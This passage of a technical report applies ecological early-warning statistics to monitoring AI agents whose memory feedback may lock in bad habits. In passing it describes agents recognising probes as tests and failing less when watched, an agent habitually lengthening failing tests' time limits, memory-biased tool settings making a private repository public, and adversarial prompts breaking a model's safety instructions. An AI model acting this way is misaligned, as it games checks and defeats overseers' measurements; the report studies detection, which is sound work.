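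For the strict grader, the approach to κ = 0.853 satisfies premise 1. If each new entry is right or wrong at random, the variance of the wrong share grows roughly in proportion to p(1 − p)/(1 − slope). It rises almost fourfold between κ = 0.38 and κ = 0.80, and more than fourfold again between 0.80 and 0.85. Autocorrelation also rises. Much of the increase comes late, as with the fold described earlier.

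The coupling would have to more than double for this to happen. Asadolahi and colleagues recalculated κ from stored records for different numbers of retrieved attempts, without running the agent again. It was 0.15 with one attempt, 0.38 with four and 0.44 with eight. Retrieving more attempts therefore raises the coupling, but not nearly enough in this agent. Language models can follow this route, as the opinion groups of De Marzo and colleagues did when they switched abruptly at a critical share of stubborn agents.

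### Alarms before a gradual change

With the lenient grader, the loop slope rises from 0.38 to 0.65 between κ = 0.38 and κ = 0.60, so recovery slows even though no tipping point lies ahead. Autocorrelation keeps rising until the memory is entirely wrong. Variance first grows by almost half, then falls to zero because a memory that is entirely wrong can no longer vary.

Sonia Kéfi and colleagues (2013) described this pattern in ecological models. In the version that Boettiger and colleagues reproduce, grazing gradually reduces a population without an abrupt shift. Variance and autocorrelation rise smoothly to a peak and then decline. The peak is sharp at a true bifurcation, but an observer who sees only the rise may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Slowing down also precedes other changes that are not catastrophic, such as when a steady state begins to oscillate gently. John Drake and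 Blaine Griffen observed it before the extinction of water fleas whose food they had reduced, even though such a population in theory shrinks smoothly to zero.

For the database agent, this kind of alarm would falsely signal lock-in, but the memory would still be getting worse. Reducing κ would bring the wrong share back down along the same path, so the alarm would justify inspecting the memory but not restoring an old checkpoint.

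### How a growing memory imitates slowing down

So far the calculations have treated each batch of new entries as if it replaced the whole memory. The BIRD agent discarded nothing, so each entry counted for less as the memory grew. Suppose that new entries make up a fraction r of the memory after each round:

p(t + 1) = (1 − r)p(t) + r[q(p(t)) + noise]

Near the resting state this gives

lag-1 autocorrelation = 1 − r(1 − loop slope)

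variance ≈ r × noise variance / [2(1 − loop slope)]

where the second formula holds for small r. As the memory grows, r shrinks. Autocorrelation then approaches 1 even if the loop slope never changes, while variance falls in proportion to r.

An agent with the measured loop slope of 0.38 that adds ten trusted notes a week has an r of 0.5 and a weekly autocorrelation of 0.69 when its memory holds 20 notes. When its memory holds 100 notes, with the same loop slope, r is 0.1 and the autocorrelation is 0.94. If r stayed at 0.5, the loop slope would have to rise to about 0.88 to produce the same increase in autocorrelation, which would put the agent close to a tipping point. Variance distinguishes the two cases because it falls by about 83% as the memory grows but would more than quadruple if stability were declining. An alarm that requires both statistics to rise would therefore not go off as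 the memory grows, unless the agent's work became more varied in the same weeks.

An operator usually knows the memory's size and can correct for it, since 1 − loop slope equals (1 − autocorrelation)/r. The correction is hard to use with a large memory because it divides one very small number by another. If a memory of fixed size 100 takes in one new entry per measurement, the autocorrelation is 0.994. Even with 1,000 measurements, the estimated loop slope has a chance error of about 0.35, which is too large to distinguish the BIRD agent from one with a loop slope of 0.7.

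The slower recovery is real, but it does not signal a tipping point. In a memory that only grows, a small disturbance shrinks in proportion to n^(slope − 1), where n is the number of entries. With a loop slope of 0.38, the memory has to triple before the disturbance halves. If something had corrupted the BIRD agent's memory when it held about 420 trusted entries, half of the disturbance would have remained at the end of the benchmark.

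Khalighi, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Memory reshapes stability landscapes*, found a similar effect in systems whose rate of change depends on their whole past. They modeled this memory with fractional derivatives, which give past states a weight that fades as a power of elapsed time. In 1,000 randomly chosen systems, memory tended to flatten the valley floor and slow recovery, even far from a tipping point. It also usually increased the push needed to move the system into the other valley. A behavior can therefore return slowly after a disturbance and still be harder to dislodge.

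In simulations by Khalighi and colleagues, memory also made measurements rougher from one moment to the next but more persistent after averaging over short periods. The same agent could therefore show low or high autocorrelation depending on how an observer averaged its behavior. The researchers recommend comparing several time scales and testing for memory explicitly before treating a rise in autocorrelation as a warning. They simulated only one form of memory, and a store of discrete notes may behave differently.

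### When only one direction of influence changes

Another false alarm can arise without any growth in memory. Suppose an agent reads notes that other people write and that its actions never change. The notes drift slowly, with a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9. The agent's behavior equals κ times the state of the notes plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. If κ rises from 0.5 to 2, the variance of the behavior rises from 1.25 to 5 and its autocorrelation from 0.18 to 0.72. Both indicators rise strongly even though there is no feedback loop and so nothing that could tip.

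Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, analyze a more extreme example of such amplification. They strengthened the amplification in a two-variable system without changing any recovery rate. Variance rose by three orders of magnitude and lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.9997, a more alarming record than a real approach to a fold produces. They also propose a test that multiplies the variance by the slowest recovery rate and divides the result by the rate at which noise supplies variance. A value above 1 proves that this kind of amplification is present, but the test needs a good estimate of the slowest recovery rate.

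An experimenter could cut the loop directly in an AI agent by stopping it from writing to its memory. If variance and autocorrelation keep rising, the agent's own notes are not causing the rise.

### A single decisive event

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) defines shock-induced tipping as one large disturbance carrying a system out of its basin. The basin does not have to change shape beforehand. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, both Sonnet models changed after a single session of notes, which fits this description better than a gradual loss of stability.

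Statistics gathered beforehand could still show how large a shock the agent could survive. In the model with the strict grader and κ = 0.80, the lower state has a wrong share of 0.32 and the border is at 0.67. A faulty tidying process would have to turn about 35 of every 100 trusted entries from right to wrong to push the memory across the border. At κ = 0.85, fewer than ten of every 100 would be enough. The loop slope rises from 0.71 at κ = 0.80 to 0.93 at κ = 0.85, so slower recovery would indicate growing vulnerability, but not whether or when someone is about to run a faulty tidying process.

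### Jumps by chance

Many small disturbances can also add up and push the system across the border, which is called noise-induced tipping. Its likelihood depends heavily on memory size. If each new entry replaces a randomly chosen old one, the variance of the wrong share is about p(1 − p)/[n(1 − slope)]. For the strict grader at κ = 0.80, a memory of 20 entries has a standard deviation of 0.19, and the border is less than two standard deviations away. With 500 entries, the standard deviation is 0.04, and the border is about nine standard deviations away. A large memory recovers slowly from a disturbance but is far less likely to tip this way, much like the systems that Khalighi and colleagues simulated.

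An agent with a small memory could therefore tip at any time, with no trend beforehand. In the model it would not flicker either, because once the error rate reaches 1, every new entry is wrong and the memory cannot jump back. A real agent would probably keep getting some answers right, so it might still flicker.

John Drake argued that observers could anticipate chance jumps because variance and autocorrelation tend to rise just before them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested this by simulating thousands of series and selecting those with an unusually large excursion. They used one model with two stable states and another with a single stable state, from which no transition is possible. In both, Kendall's τ tended to be positive before the excursion. A series moving quickly in one direction has high variance and autocorrelation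 whether or not it is heading for a new state, so the pattern shows only that a large excursion is under way.

The excursion also leaves little time to respond. The average wait for an excursion of size L grows roughly as e^(L²/σ²), but the excursion itself takes a time proportional only to log(L/σ). As with the beehive alarms, whether such a brief signal is useful depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) attributes the same point to Drake.

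A chance jump can also happen before the system reaches a bifurcation, and Chekroun and Lucarini show how quickly this danger grows. Near a fold, the height of the ridge falls as the 3/2 power of the remaining distance, while the recovery rate falls only as the square root. When a quarter of the distance remains, recovery is half as fast as it was, but the ridge is only an eighth as high. If the exponent in the waiting-time formula started at 16, it is now 2, and a jump is about a million times more likely in any given period. In a noisy agent, the jump may well come before the indicators have risen far.

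### Commitment before there is anything to lose

An agent may also commit to a habit before it has any stable behavior. The standard model of this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

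Early draws have the most influence on the final share of red. After ten draws that leave nine red balls and three blue, that share has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of only 0.12. Adding six blue balls at this point would restore an even split, but if the urn grows to 90 red and 30 blue, it would take 60. A coding agent that chooses between two repairs according to how often each has worked could settle on one in the same way, even if both are equally good.

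In a simple urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals the share of red balls. Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, replaced this rule with an S-shaped one of the same form as the one De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models. The urn therefore also describes a model that keeps adding its own choices to a list and conforming to it. If conformity is strong enough and the bias is small, the urn has two stable shares, and which one it reaches depends on chance. The first ball's influence then never fades completely. If there is only one stable share, that influence decays as t^(slope − 1), as slowly as in the growing memory. Mori and Hisakado connect the case of two stable shares to the economics of technology lock-in.

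People can behave like such an urn. In *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), volunteers answered two-choice questions one after another and could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option. The fitted curves had two stable states at the two harder settings and one at the two easier ones. When the volunteers had little evidence of their own, early answers could lead the whole sequence to the wrong option.

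No early-warning statistic can warn of lock-in here, because the urn does not leave an old stable state. It starts near the border between two basins and moves into one of them. From the first step, each new ball changes the share less, so successive shares become more alike. This pattern is the same whether the urn is settling on the better option or the worse one.

Forgetting can prevent this kind of commitment. Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2021), in *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviors of autocorrelation function*, show that if the influence of past draws fades exponentially, the share in the simple urn keeps returning to its average and never freezes. If the influence fades more slowly, as a power of time, the share can either keep returning to its average or freeze, with an abrupt change between the two behaviors. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*,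 found a related trade-off in simulations of people and AI systems working in sequence. Agents that weighted all remembered results equally amplified whatever they inherited, good or bad. Agents that favored recent results corrected a bad start more easily but became erratic in larger tasks.

### Conditions that change too fast

A stable behavior can fail without weakening if the conditions around it move faster than it can follow. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, describe this rate-induced tipping as a valley that keeps its shape but slides sideways, with a ball that lags behind and climbs the trailing slope. Their equation is

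dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

The attractor lies at −λ − 1 and the border at −λ + 1, so they are always 2 units apart. The recovery rate is 2 at every fixed λ, and the valley does not become less stable as λ changes.

Ritchie and Sieber moved λ by 3 units, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. They kept the speed slightly below that at which the ball would have escaped without noise, and added small random disturbances. When the valley was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only just started to rise, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Escapes were most frequent about 1.5 time units after the valley's peak speed. That delay leaves some warning, but it is only three times the recovery time of 0.5. For a habit that takes a week to recover from a disturbance, the delay would be about three weeks.

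Lock-in gives more warning when the valley speeds up slowly. If the valley slides at a constant speed v, the ball settles at a fixed distance behind the valley floor and recovers from disturbances at a rate of 2√(1 − v). This rate falls to zero as v approaches 1, just as it does near an ordinary fold. A company that gradually reorganized its software more often could therefore detect its coding agent approaching the threshold, whereas a single month of rapid reorganization might carry the agent past it with hardly any warning.

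In this equation, the highest constant speed the ball can follow is the recovery rate multiplied by a quarter of the distance to the border. An agent with a large memory recovers slowly, so it can only follow slow changes. If its memory doubles while the rate of new entries stays the same, it can follow changes only half as fast. A larger memory therefore reduces the danger from chance jumps but increases the danger from fast change.

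The usual statistics have trouble separating systems that fail from systems that keep up with changing conditions, as in the simplified model of the Atlantic circulation. In the simulations in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, an indicator that also used the history of those conditions separated them better, because it could detect that the system had fallen behind. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to record changes in the software alongside the agent's behavior and measure how long its habits take to adapt.

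*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* notes that this route can hardly be strictly separated from noise-induced tipping when disturbances are strongly correlated over time. For example, a month of similar tasks could count as either a long disturbance or a change in conditions.

### Habits that harden

In all of these routes except the urn, the agent leaves one stable behavior for another. But it may also become locked into its current behavior if that behavior grows harder to change. The valley around that behavior deepens, the agent recovers from disturbances faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall.

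Suppose, for example, that conformity β rises from 1.2 to 2 in an opinion group that has no bias but already favors one opinion. According to the formula of De Marzo and colleagues, the recovery rate rises from 0.32 to 0.83 per round, which lowers the autocorrelation between rounds from 0.73 to 0.43. The variance of the group's opinion falls about eighteenfold. An observer would read both declines as signs of safety, but the group has become more locked in, since the opposing bias needed to overturn the majority has risen from 0.05 to 0.27. The loss of variety during reinforcement learning follows the same pattern.

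The same fall can precede an escape. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) studied a valley that narrows while the ridge beside it keeps its height. The steeper sides return the ball faster and hold it closer to the valley floor, but the ridge is also closer. Narrowing the valley by a factor k has the same effect on the chance of escape as speeding up time by k², so halving the width makes the ball escape four times as fast.

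A simulation illustrated this with a population that needs a minimum size to survive and whose territory is shrinking. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, yet none of 5,000 simulated populations survived beyond 871 time units. For an agent, narrowing might mean handling its usual tasks more and more consistently while being disrupted by smaller departures from them.

Titus and colleagues point out that falling statistics are a false alarm for escape if the valley is also getting deeper, but someone worried about lock-in wants to detect a deepening valley. Measurements of ordinary behavior may not show whether the valley is deepening, because they mostly record what happens near its floor. If a valley flattens and narrows at the same time, the effects can cancel and leave no trend in either statistic. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a hunted population in which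 variance falls but autocorrelation rises before a collapse.

The table lists the routes, what each would do to the two statistics, and whether an observer could expect a useful warning.

| Route or change | Expected signature | Chance of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling rises slowly, strict grader | Variance and autocorrelation rise, mostly near the end | Good, if the change is slow and measurements are plentiful |
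| Coupling rises slowly, lenient grader | Autocorrelation rises; variance rises, then falls | An alarm is likely, but the change is gradual and reversible |
| Memory grows, behavior stays stable | Autocorrelation approaches 1; variance falls | False alarm if the observer uses autocorrelation alone |
| Notes written by others gain influence | Both rise | False alarm |
| One decisive note or rewrite | No change beforehand | None for the event; slow recovery may reveal vulnerability |
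| Chance jump | No trend, then a brief rise during the jump | Very short |
| Early chance commitment | Movements shrink from the start | None |
| Rapid change in conditions | Both rise late | Short, with false alarms in agents that keep up |
| Existing habit hardens | Both fall | The usual alarm stays silent |
| Basin narrows | Both fall | The usual alarm stays silent while the risk of escape grows |

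## Measuring an agent's behavior and judging an alarm

Even when an agent's stability declines slowly, a useful warning depends on premises 3 and 4. The recorded series has to track the behavior that is losing stability, and alarms based on it have to be right often enough and come early enough to act on.

### What to record

The simplest choice is a set of fixed probes. Ding and colleagues used 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and view of itself as a programmer. Because the questions never change, a change in the scores must come from elsewhere, possibly from the judge model that scores the answers. Scores from different judges correlated at 0.75, but their agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore also counted features of the text, such as hedging phrases, blank lines and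 length, and found the same broad shift. In another test, they asked the model for a single command with no introduction and used a program to check the format.

Such probes measure an agent's manner, which may have little to do with the habit that is locking in. Tool calls are closer to what the agent does. Each call sets parameters that usually have only a few permitted values, so a simple rule can score them without a judge. Dabas and colleagues scored settings this way in their memory experiments, for example when an agent made a private code repository public. They also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 with settings that irrelevant memories might shift. In a follow-up test, they produced such a shift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. An operator could use a similar scan to decide in advance which settings to watch.

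Tool calls have two drawbacks as a measure. The agent's work determines which tools it uses, so a risky setting may come up only twice a month. The measure can also jump from one extreme to the other. Dabas and colleagues found that drift could be close to its maximum when only a small fraction of the memories were biased, which leaves few intermediate values that would show a gradual change.

Text embeddings can track behavior that has no fixed set of options. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, compared users' prompts with sentences that describe good and bad working practices. The drift score is the average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus the average for the three closest bad ones. On real coding sessions, the score had an AUC of 0.83. In an earlier test, rewriting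 the reference sentences from abstract maxims into concrete descriptions of tasks raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79.

However, this score measures the user's request, not the agent's response. It could fall because a user starts asking for shortcuts, even if the agent refuses them all. The system also inserts its alerts into the model's context and revises its reference sentences after feedback, so both the agent and the measure change during monitoring. To look for lock-in, an observer would have to score the agent's output against fixed reference sentences and keep the results from the agent.

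An observer with access to the model's weights can also measure its activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses, one that shows a trait and one that does not. A short description of the trait is enough to generate both groups automatically. Projecting later activations onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is present.

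Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a more general measure in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They then subtracted the average activations of the role-playing responses from those of the model answering as itself. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from other characters towards the model's usual helpful persona.

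A low position on the axis is an imprecise warning sign. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In coding conversations, the models stayed close to their usual persona, so a coding agent could lock into a habit of lengthening time limits without moving along this axis.

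A vector for a narrower trait, such as haste, might be better at detecting the coding agent's habit. In one open-weight model, Dabas and colleagues found that memories of a user's impatience or thrift pushed activations in the same direction as explicit instructions to be impatient or thrifty. But most users of commercial models can't access activations, and those who can must recompute the vectors for each new model.

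### How stable behavior hides a weakening one

Most measures mix several behaviors, of which only one may be losing stability. In September 2026, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out what this does to a warning. Let X be the part of the system that is approaching a fold, Y an independent part that stays stable, and θ the angle between the measured direction Z and X. Then

Z = cos θ · X + sin θ · Y

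Var(Z) = cos²θ · Var(X) + sin²θ · Var(Y)

As the fold approaches, Var(X) grows without limit and eventually dominates Var(Z), unless Z does not depend on X at all. Until then, the constant contribution from Y can hide the growth.

Suppose X at first contributes 0.5 to the measured variance, Y contributes a constant 5, and an alarm goes off when the total has risen by half. If the observer could measure X alone, the alarm would go off with 44% of the distance to the fold remaining. With the mixture, it goes off when X's contribution reaches 3.25, with only 2.4% of the distance remaining. An observer who ignores Y and estimates the distance from the total variance also overestimates how much remains. With 25% of the distance left, the total has risen from 5.5 to 6, and the usual formula gives a remaining distance of 84%.

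Autocorrelation has the same problem, because the measured value is an average of the autocorrelations of X and Y, weighted by how much each contributes to the variance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal does not show that a system is far from a transition. An agent's quality score averaged over many kinds of task is a mixture of this sort.

Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, follow several variables at once. They fit

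X(n + 1) = c + A·X(n) + ξ

where X is now a list of measurements, c is a constant, ξ is noise and the matrix A describes how deviations in each variable carry over to all of them. The eigenvalues of A give the carry-over of each separate pattern of deviation, so a weakening pattern can show up even if no single variable isolates it. In one of their examples with two variables, the autocorrelation of the slow variable rose before the shift while that of the fast one showed no trend. The method needs more data, since five variables mean 25 entries in A where a single series has one.

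Choosing variables well can reduce the amount of data needed. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators approaching synchronization. On two performance measures, monitoring three to five well-chosen oscillators worked nearly as well as monitoring all of them. They chose these oscillators by their behavior near the transition, which required observing the whole network once. An operator could similarly run a large set of probes for a while and keep the most informative ones. Keeping the probes whose answers fluctuate most would be risky, though, because some answers vary only by chance.

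### What counts as a time step

An agent has no obvious equivalent of a lake's daily cycle, so an observer can count time in turns, sessions, memory writes or weight updates. The choice affects autocorrelation. Even "turn" can mean either a user turn or an agent step, and the longest session that Ding and colleagues examined in detail had 1,242 of the former and 9,643 of the latter.

The best unit of time for a feedback loop is one pass through the loop, which for a loop through memory means one write. Suppose 90% of any deviation carries over from one write to the next. If the agent writes five notes per session, the autocorrelation between sessions is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If its workload falls and it writes only one note per session, the autocorrelation between sessions rises to 0.90. That rise would look alarming, even though the autocorrelation between writes has stayed at 0.90.

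Counting writes has its own bias if the agent mostly writes when something unusual happens, because ordinary periods then hardly appear in the series. Counting sessions is a workable compromise for agents that read their notes at the start of each session, if the observer also logs the number of writes. For online updates, each new checkpoint is a step. At Composer's pace of about five hours per cycle, 200 steps take about six weeks.

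Measuring every turn gives the most data, but the measurements follow a pattern within each session. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 sessions in which voice agents supported older adults. According to labels on each response, drift was rare at the start of most types of session and most frequent in the later middle. In memory check-ins, it peaked at 30% of responses, between 70% and 80% of the way through. A series of measurements that runs from one session into the next would rise and fall with this cycle. Comparing the same stage of each session avoids this.

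### Distortions from tasks, upgrades and tests

The odds of drift in the care study also varied with the type of session, and were between 3 and 36 times as high in physical wellness sessions as in other types. If an agent's schedule shifted towards these sessions, its overall drift rate would rise even if its behavior in each type stayed the same.

Similar tasks and requests also tend to come in runs, which adds correlated noise. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the change in position since the previous response. They infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. If so, much of the autocorrelation in a series of these positions would come from users staying on one subject. But users' messages also depend on the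 conversation so far, so some of their apparent effect could be real carry-over from the model's previous position. Including that previous position in the same regression would help separate the two.

A model upgrade can cause a false alarm. Across models, the average drift gap in the experiment by Ding and colleagues ranged from −0.15 to 0.83, so replacing one model with another can greatly change the level of a series. Suppose daily scores fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an upgrade in the middle of the window raises their average by 0.4. The variance over the window rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the autocorrelation from zero to about 0.8, although nothing is slowing down. New standing instructions or a new judge model can have the same effect. The observer has to start a new series after each such change, or run the old and new versions side by side to measure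 the shift.

One-off events mainly affect the variance. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the example of a once-in-a-century drought and recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation show similar trends. This rule would reject many false alarms caused by an outage or an unusual project. It would also have rejected the useful alarms in the fertilized lakes, where only the standard deviation gave a warning. The rule would not reject false alarms caused by an upgrade or by the growing influence of notes written by others, because both indicators rise in those cases.

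Counting failures creates a further distortion. If an agent fails each of n probes independently with probability p, the variance of its measured failure rate is

p(1 − p)/n

With 50 probes, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 20% increases the sampling variance from 0.00095 to 0.0032, a factor of 3.4, even if the agent recovers as fast as before. An observer can subtract this variance and look for a trend in what remains.

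Sampling noise also lowers the measured autocorrelation, because chance errors in one measurement do not carry over to the next. Suppose the true failure rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and an autocorrelation of 0.8. The measured autocorrelation is about 0.39 with 50 probes and 0.72 with 500. If the average failure rate then rises to 20%, the measured autocorrelation with 50 probes drops to about 0.18. *Correlations at criticality in ecological communities* (2026) describes a similar loss in counts of rare species, where the signal is strongest in the species that are hardest to count.

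The same paper warns against windows that are short compared with the time a system takes to recover. In such windows, slow fluctuations look like trends and produce extreme correlations between species, which are hard to tell from a genuine signal. Two unrelated habits of an agent could likewise seem linked because both happened to drift during the same few weeks.

Agents may also recognize a probe as a test. Ding and colleagues introduced every probe with the same request to set the coding task aside, which makes the probes easy to spot. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time in ordinary work and 2% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of probes, its measured failure rate is 3.8%. If new wording lowers recognition to 60%, the measured rate rises to 9.2%, even though the agent's ordinary behavior hasn't changed. Missing a real change is more dangerous than seeing a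 false one, and an agent that recognizes every probe could keep giving the expected answers while its habits change. Tool-call settings from real work are therefore a useful cross-check.

Probes can also alter what they measure. An agent that stores its answers may read them later and repeat them, which raises autocorrelation. Probing a copy of the agent and then discarding it, as Ding and colleagues did, prevents this. Bees can't be copied, and *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* notes that every reliable way to measure a single bee's health kills the bee.

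### How much data an alarm needs

Suppose the observer has removed these distortions and wants to know whether autocorrelation has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. An estimate of autocorrelation a from n measurements has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about

√[(1 − a²)/n]

With 50 measurements in each of two separate windows, the estimates have standard errors of 0.12 and 0.10, and their difference has a standard error of 0.16. The true difference of 0.2 is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, or 2.5 with 200 measurements per window. The table shows how often a test would detect the rise if the observer accepted false alarms in 5% of stable agents.

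| Measurements per window | Difference in standard errors | Chance of detecting the rise | Total time at one measurement a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 20% | 40 days |
| 50 | 1.3 | 35% | 100 days |
| 100 | 1.8 | 55% | 200 days |
| 200 | 2.5 | 81% | 400 days |
| 400 | 3.6 | 97% | 800 days |

Measuring more often over the same period helps only a little, because closely spaced readings largely repeat one another. Even continuous measurement over two periods of 50 days would raise the difference only from 1.3 to about 1.6 standard errors. The number of disturbances and recoveries in the record limits how clearly the difference can show. Copying the agent, which a later section describes, could supply more of them.

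With very little data, an alarm may contain no information. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) simulated series of 18 points with shifts of different sizes and tested for rising variance before each shift. The test gave a warning in 73% to 74% of the series, whether the coming shift was small or ten times as large. The paper attributes this to the window before the shift, which had only four points and so often showed a rising trend by chance. A method for detecting shifts that have already happened found 47% of moderate shifts and all of the large ones. For an agent with only a few weeks of history, checking whether a habit has already changed may be more realistic than forecasting the change.

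Using many indicators increases the number of false alarms. If an observer tests 25 independent probes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. Repeated checks also increase false alarms. The bee researchers required their alarm condition to hold for five days in a row, but this gives limited protection when the windows on successive days share nearly all their data.

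Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, propose a way to estimate an alarm's error rates for a particular series. They fit two models to the data. In one the recovery rate is constant, and in the other the system approaches a fold at a steady pace. They then compute

δ = 2(log L₁ − log L₀)

where L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of the data under the approaching and the constant model. A large δ favors the model with an approaching fold, but that model can fit better by chance because it has an extra parameter. They therefore simulate 500 series from each fitted model and calculate δ again for every one. The more the two sets of results overlap, the more false alarms or missed warnings the observer must accept.

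They found that common indicators had high error rates even under favorable assumptions, and that comparing the models directly worked better. For an agent, this calculation could show before deployment whether the planned record would be long enough to be useful. It still assumes that any loss of stability would resemble a fold bifurcation, and it can't correct for an upgrade or a change in tasks that neither model includes.

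### Choosing cases by their outcome

Testing an alarm by looking for warning signs only in the histories of agents that locked in can mislead. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population whose stability never changed and selected the runs in which it collapsed by chance. These runs tended to show rising variance and autocorrelation before the collapse, as a system approaching a bifurcation would.

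The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake a prosecutor might make in court, arguing that because an innocent person is unlikely to match the evidence, someone who matches it is unlikely to be innocent. But if the police found the suspect by searching a large database, a few innocent people would match by chance. Someone who studies only systems that collapsed makes a related mistake by treating the chance that a collapsed system had shown a rising trend as the chance that a system with a rising trend will collapse.

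Suppose 1,000 agents don't change in stability, but 20 of them jump to a bad habit by chance. Perhaps 16 of the 20 show a rising indicator beforehand. An analyst who reads only the 20 incident reports would conclude that the indicator catches 80% of cases. But if 30% of the other 980 agents also show a rise, then 310 agents show one in total, and only 16 of those, about 5%, jump.

In their exchange with John Drake about chance jumps, described in the previous section, Boettiger and Hastings agreed that users of warning signals need decision theory. The first step is to list the other situations that could have produced the same data.

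Incident reports about AI agents are especially prone to this bias, because people rarely publish the history of an agent that kept working normally. An operator can avoid it by choosing the agents, indicators and alarm levels before knowing the outcome, then keeping every agent's records. Running many copies of an agent from the same starting point would also show how often the indicators rise without a later jump.

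### What an alarm is worth

Even an unbiased test can give mostly false alarms if lock-in is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents (1%) lock in during a given period. An alarm with 80% sensitivity detects 80 of them. If it also goes off for 10% of the other 9,900 agents, it produces 990 false alarms. Only about 7% of the 1,070 alarms are then true.

The table gives the share of alarms that are true under other assumptions, with the same sensitivity. Nobody yet knows which row applies to deployed agents.

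| Agents that lock in | 10% false positives | 5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 1% | 7% | 14% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 64% | 90% |

Reducing false positives raises the share of alarms that are true much more than catching the remaining cases does. If 1% of agents lock in and the false-positive rate is 10%, catching every case would raise that share only from 7% to 9%. But a stricter alarm also misses more cases. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* reports that its method produced very few false positives but had difficulty detecting small increases in correlation.

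These rates also have to cover the whole monitoring period. If an operator ran a test with a 10% false-positive rate every week and the results were independent, a healthy agent would almost certainly trigger at least one false alarm in a year.

A 7% chance of lock-in can still justify a cheap response. The response is worthwhile when

(chance that the alarm is true) × (loss from lock-in) × (share of the loss that the response prevents) > (cost of the response)

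Suppose lock-in takes 40 hours of work to repair, and a one-hour review of the agent's notes prevents it half the time. Each review after an alarm then saves about 1.5 hours of repair on average, more than the hour it takes. Reviewing an agent at random would save only 0.2 hours. Restoring an old checkpoint might always prevent lock-in, but that would save only three hours on average, so it is a bad response to this alarm if it discards ten hours' worth of useful learning.

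The reply depends on people continuing to review carefully. With about 12 false alarms for every true one, reviewers may start to skim. In this example, the reviews are worth doing only if they prevent at least about a third of the true cases. A second test can reduce the number of reviews. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 39% of agents that fail both tests are heading for lock-in. A second statistic from the same series would not have independent errors, because a change in tasks or a model upgrade could trigger both.

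An alarm is also more useful if it identifies the behavior that is changing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared five ways of reminding a language model of its assigned persona while it played a student. Using measurements only to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a regular schedule. Reminders that addressed the behavior that had slipped were associated with the largest reduction in drift, although the persona still weakened in every condition. By the same logic, rising variance in an overall score might add little to a weekly review of the coding agent's notes. A rise in the share of failing tests for which the agent lengthens the time limit would direct the reviewer to the note that needs correcting.

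## Tests of warning signs in language models and neural networks

A student looked for early warnings in 26 long conversations with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. In 14 conversations, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't". In the other 12, it had a safety instruction and received adversarial prompts meant to make it break that instruction. The model broke its instructions in 21 of the 26 conversations. In 20 of those, the break was abrupt, most often near turn 10, and variance did not spike beforehand.

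The student also recorded the model's activations and used those from turn 5 to predict which conversations would eventually fail. The predictions were right 71.4% of the time, which matches 10 of the 14 conversations about contractions. All 12 safety conversations failed, so 9 of these 14 must have failed. The predictions were therefore hardly better than predicting failure every time, which would have been right in 9 cases.

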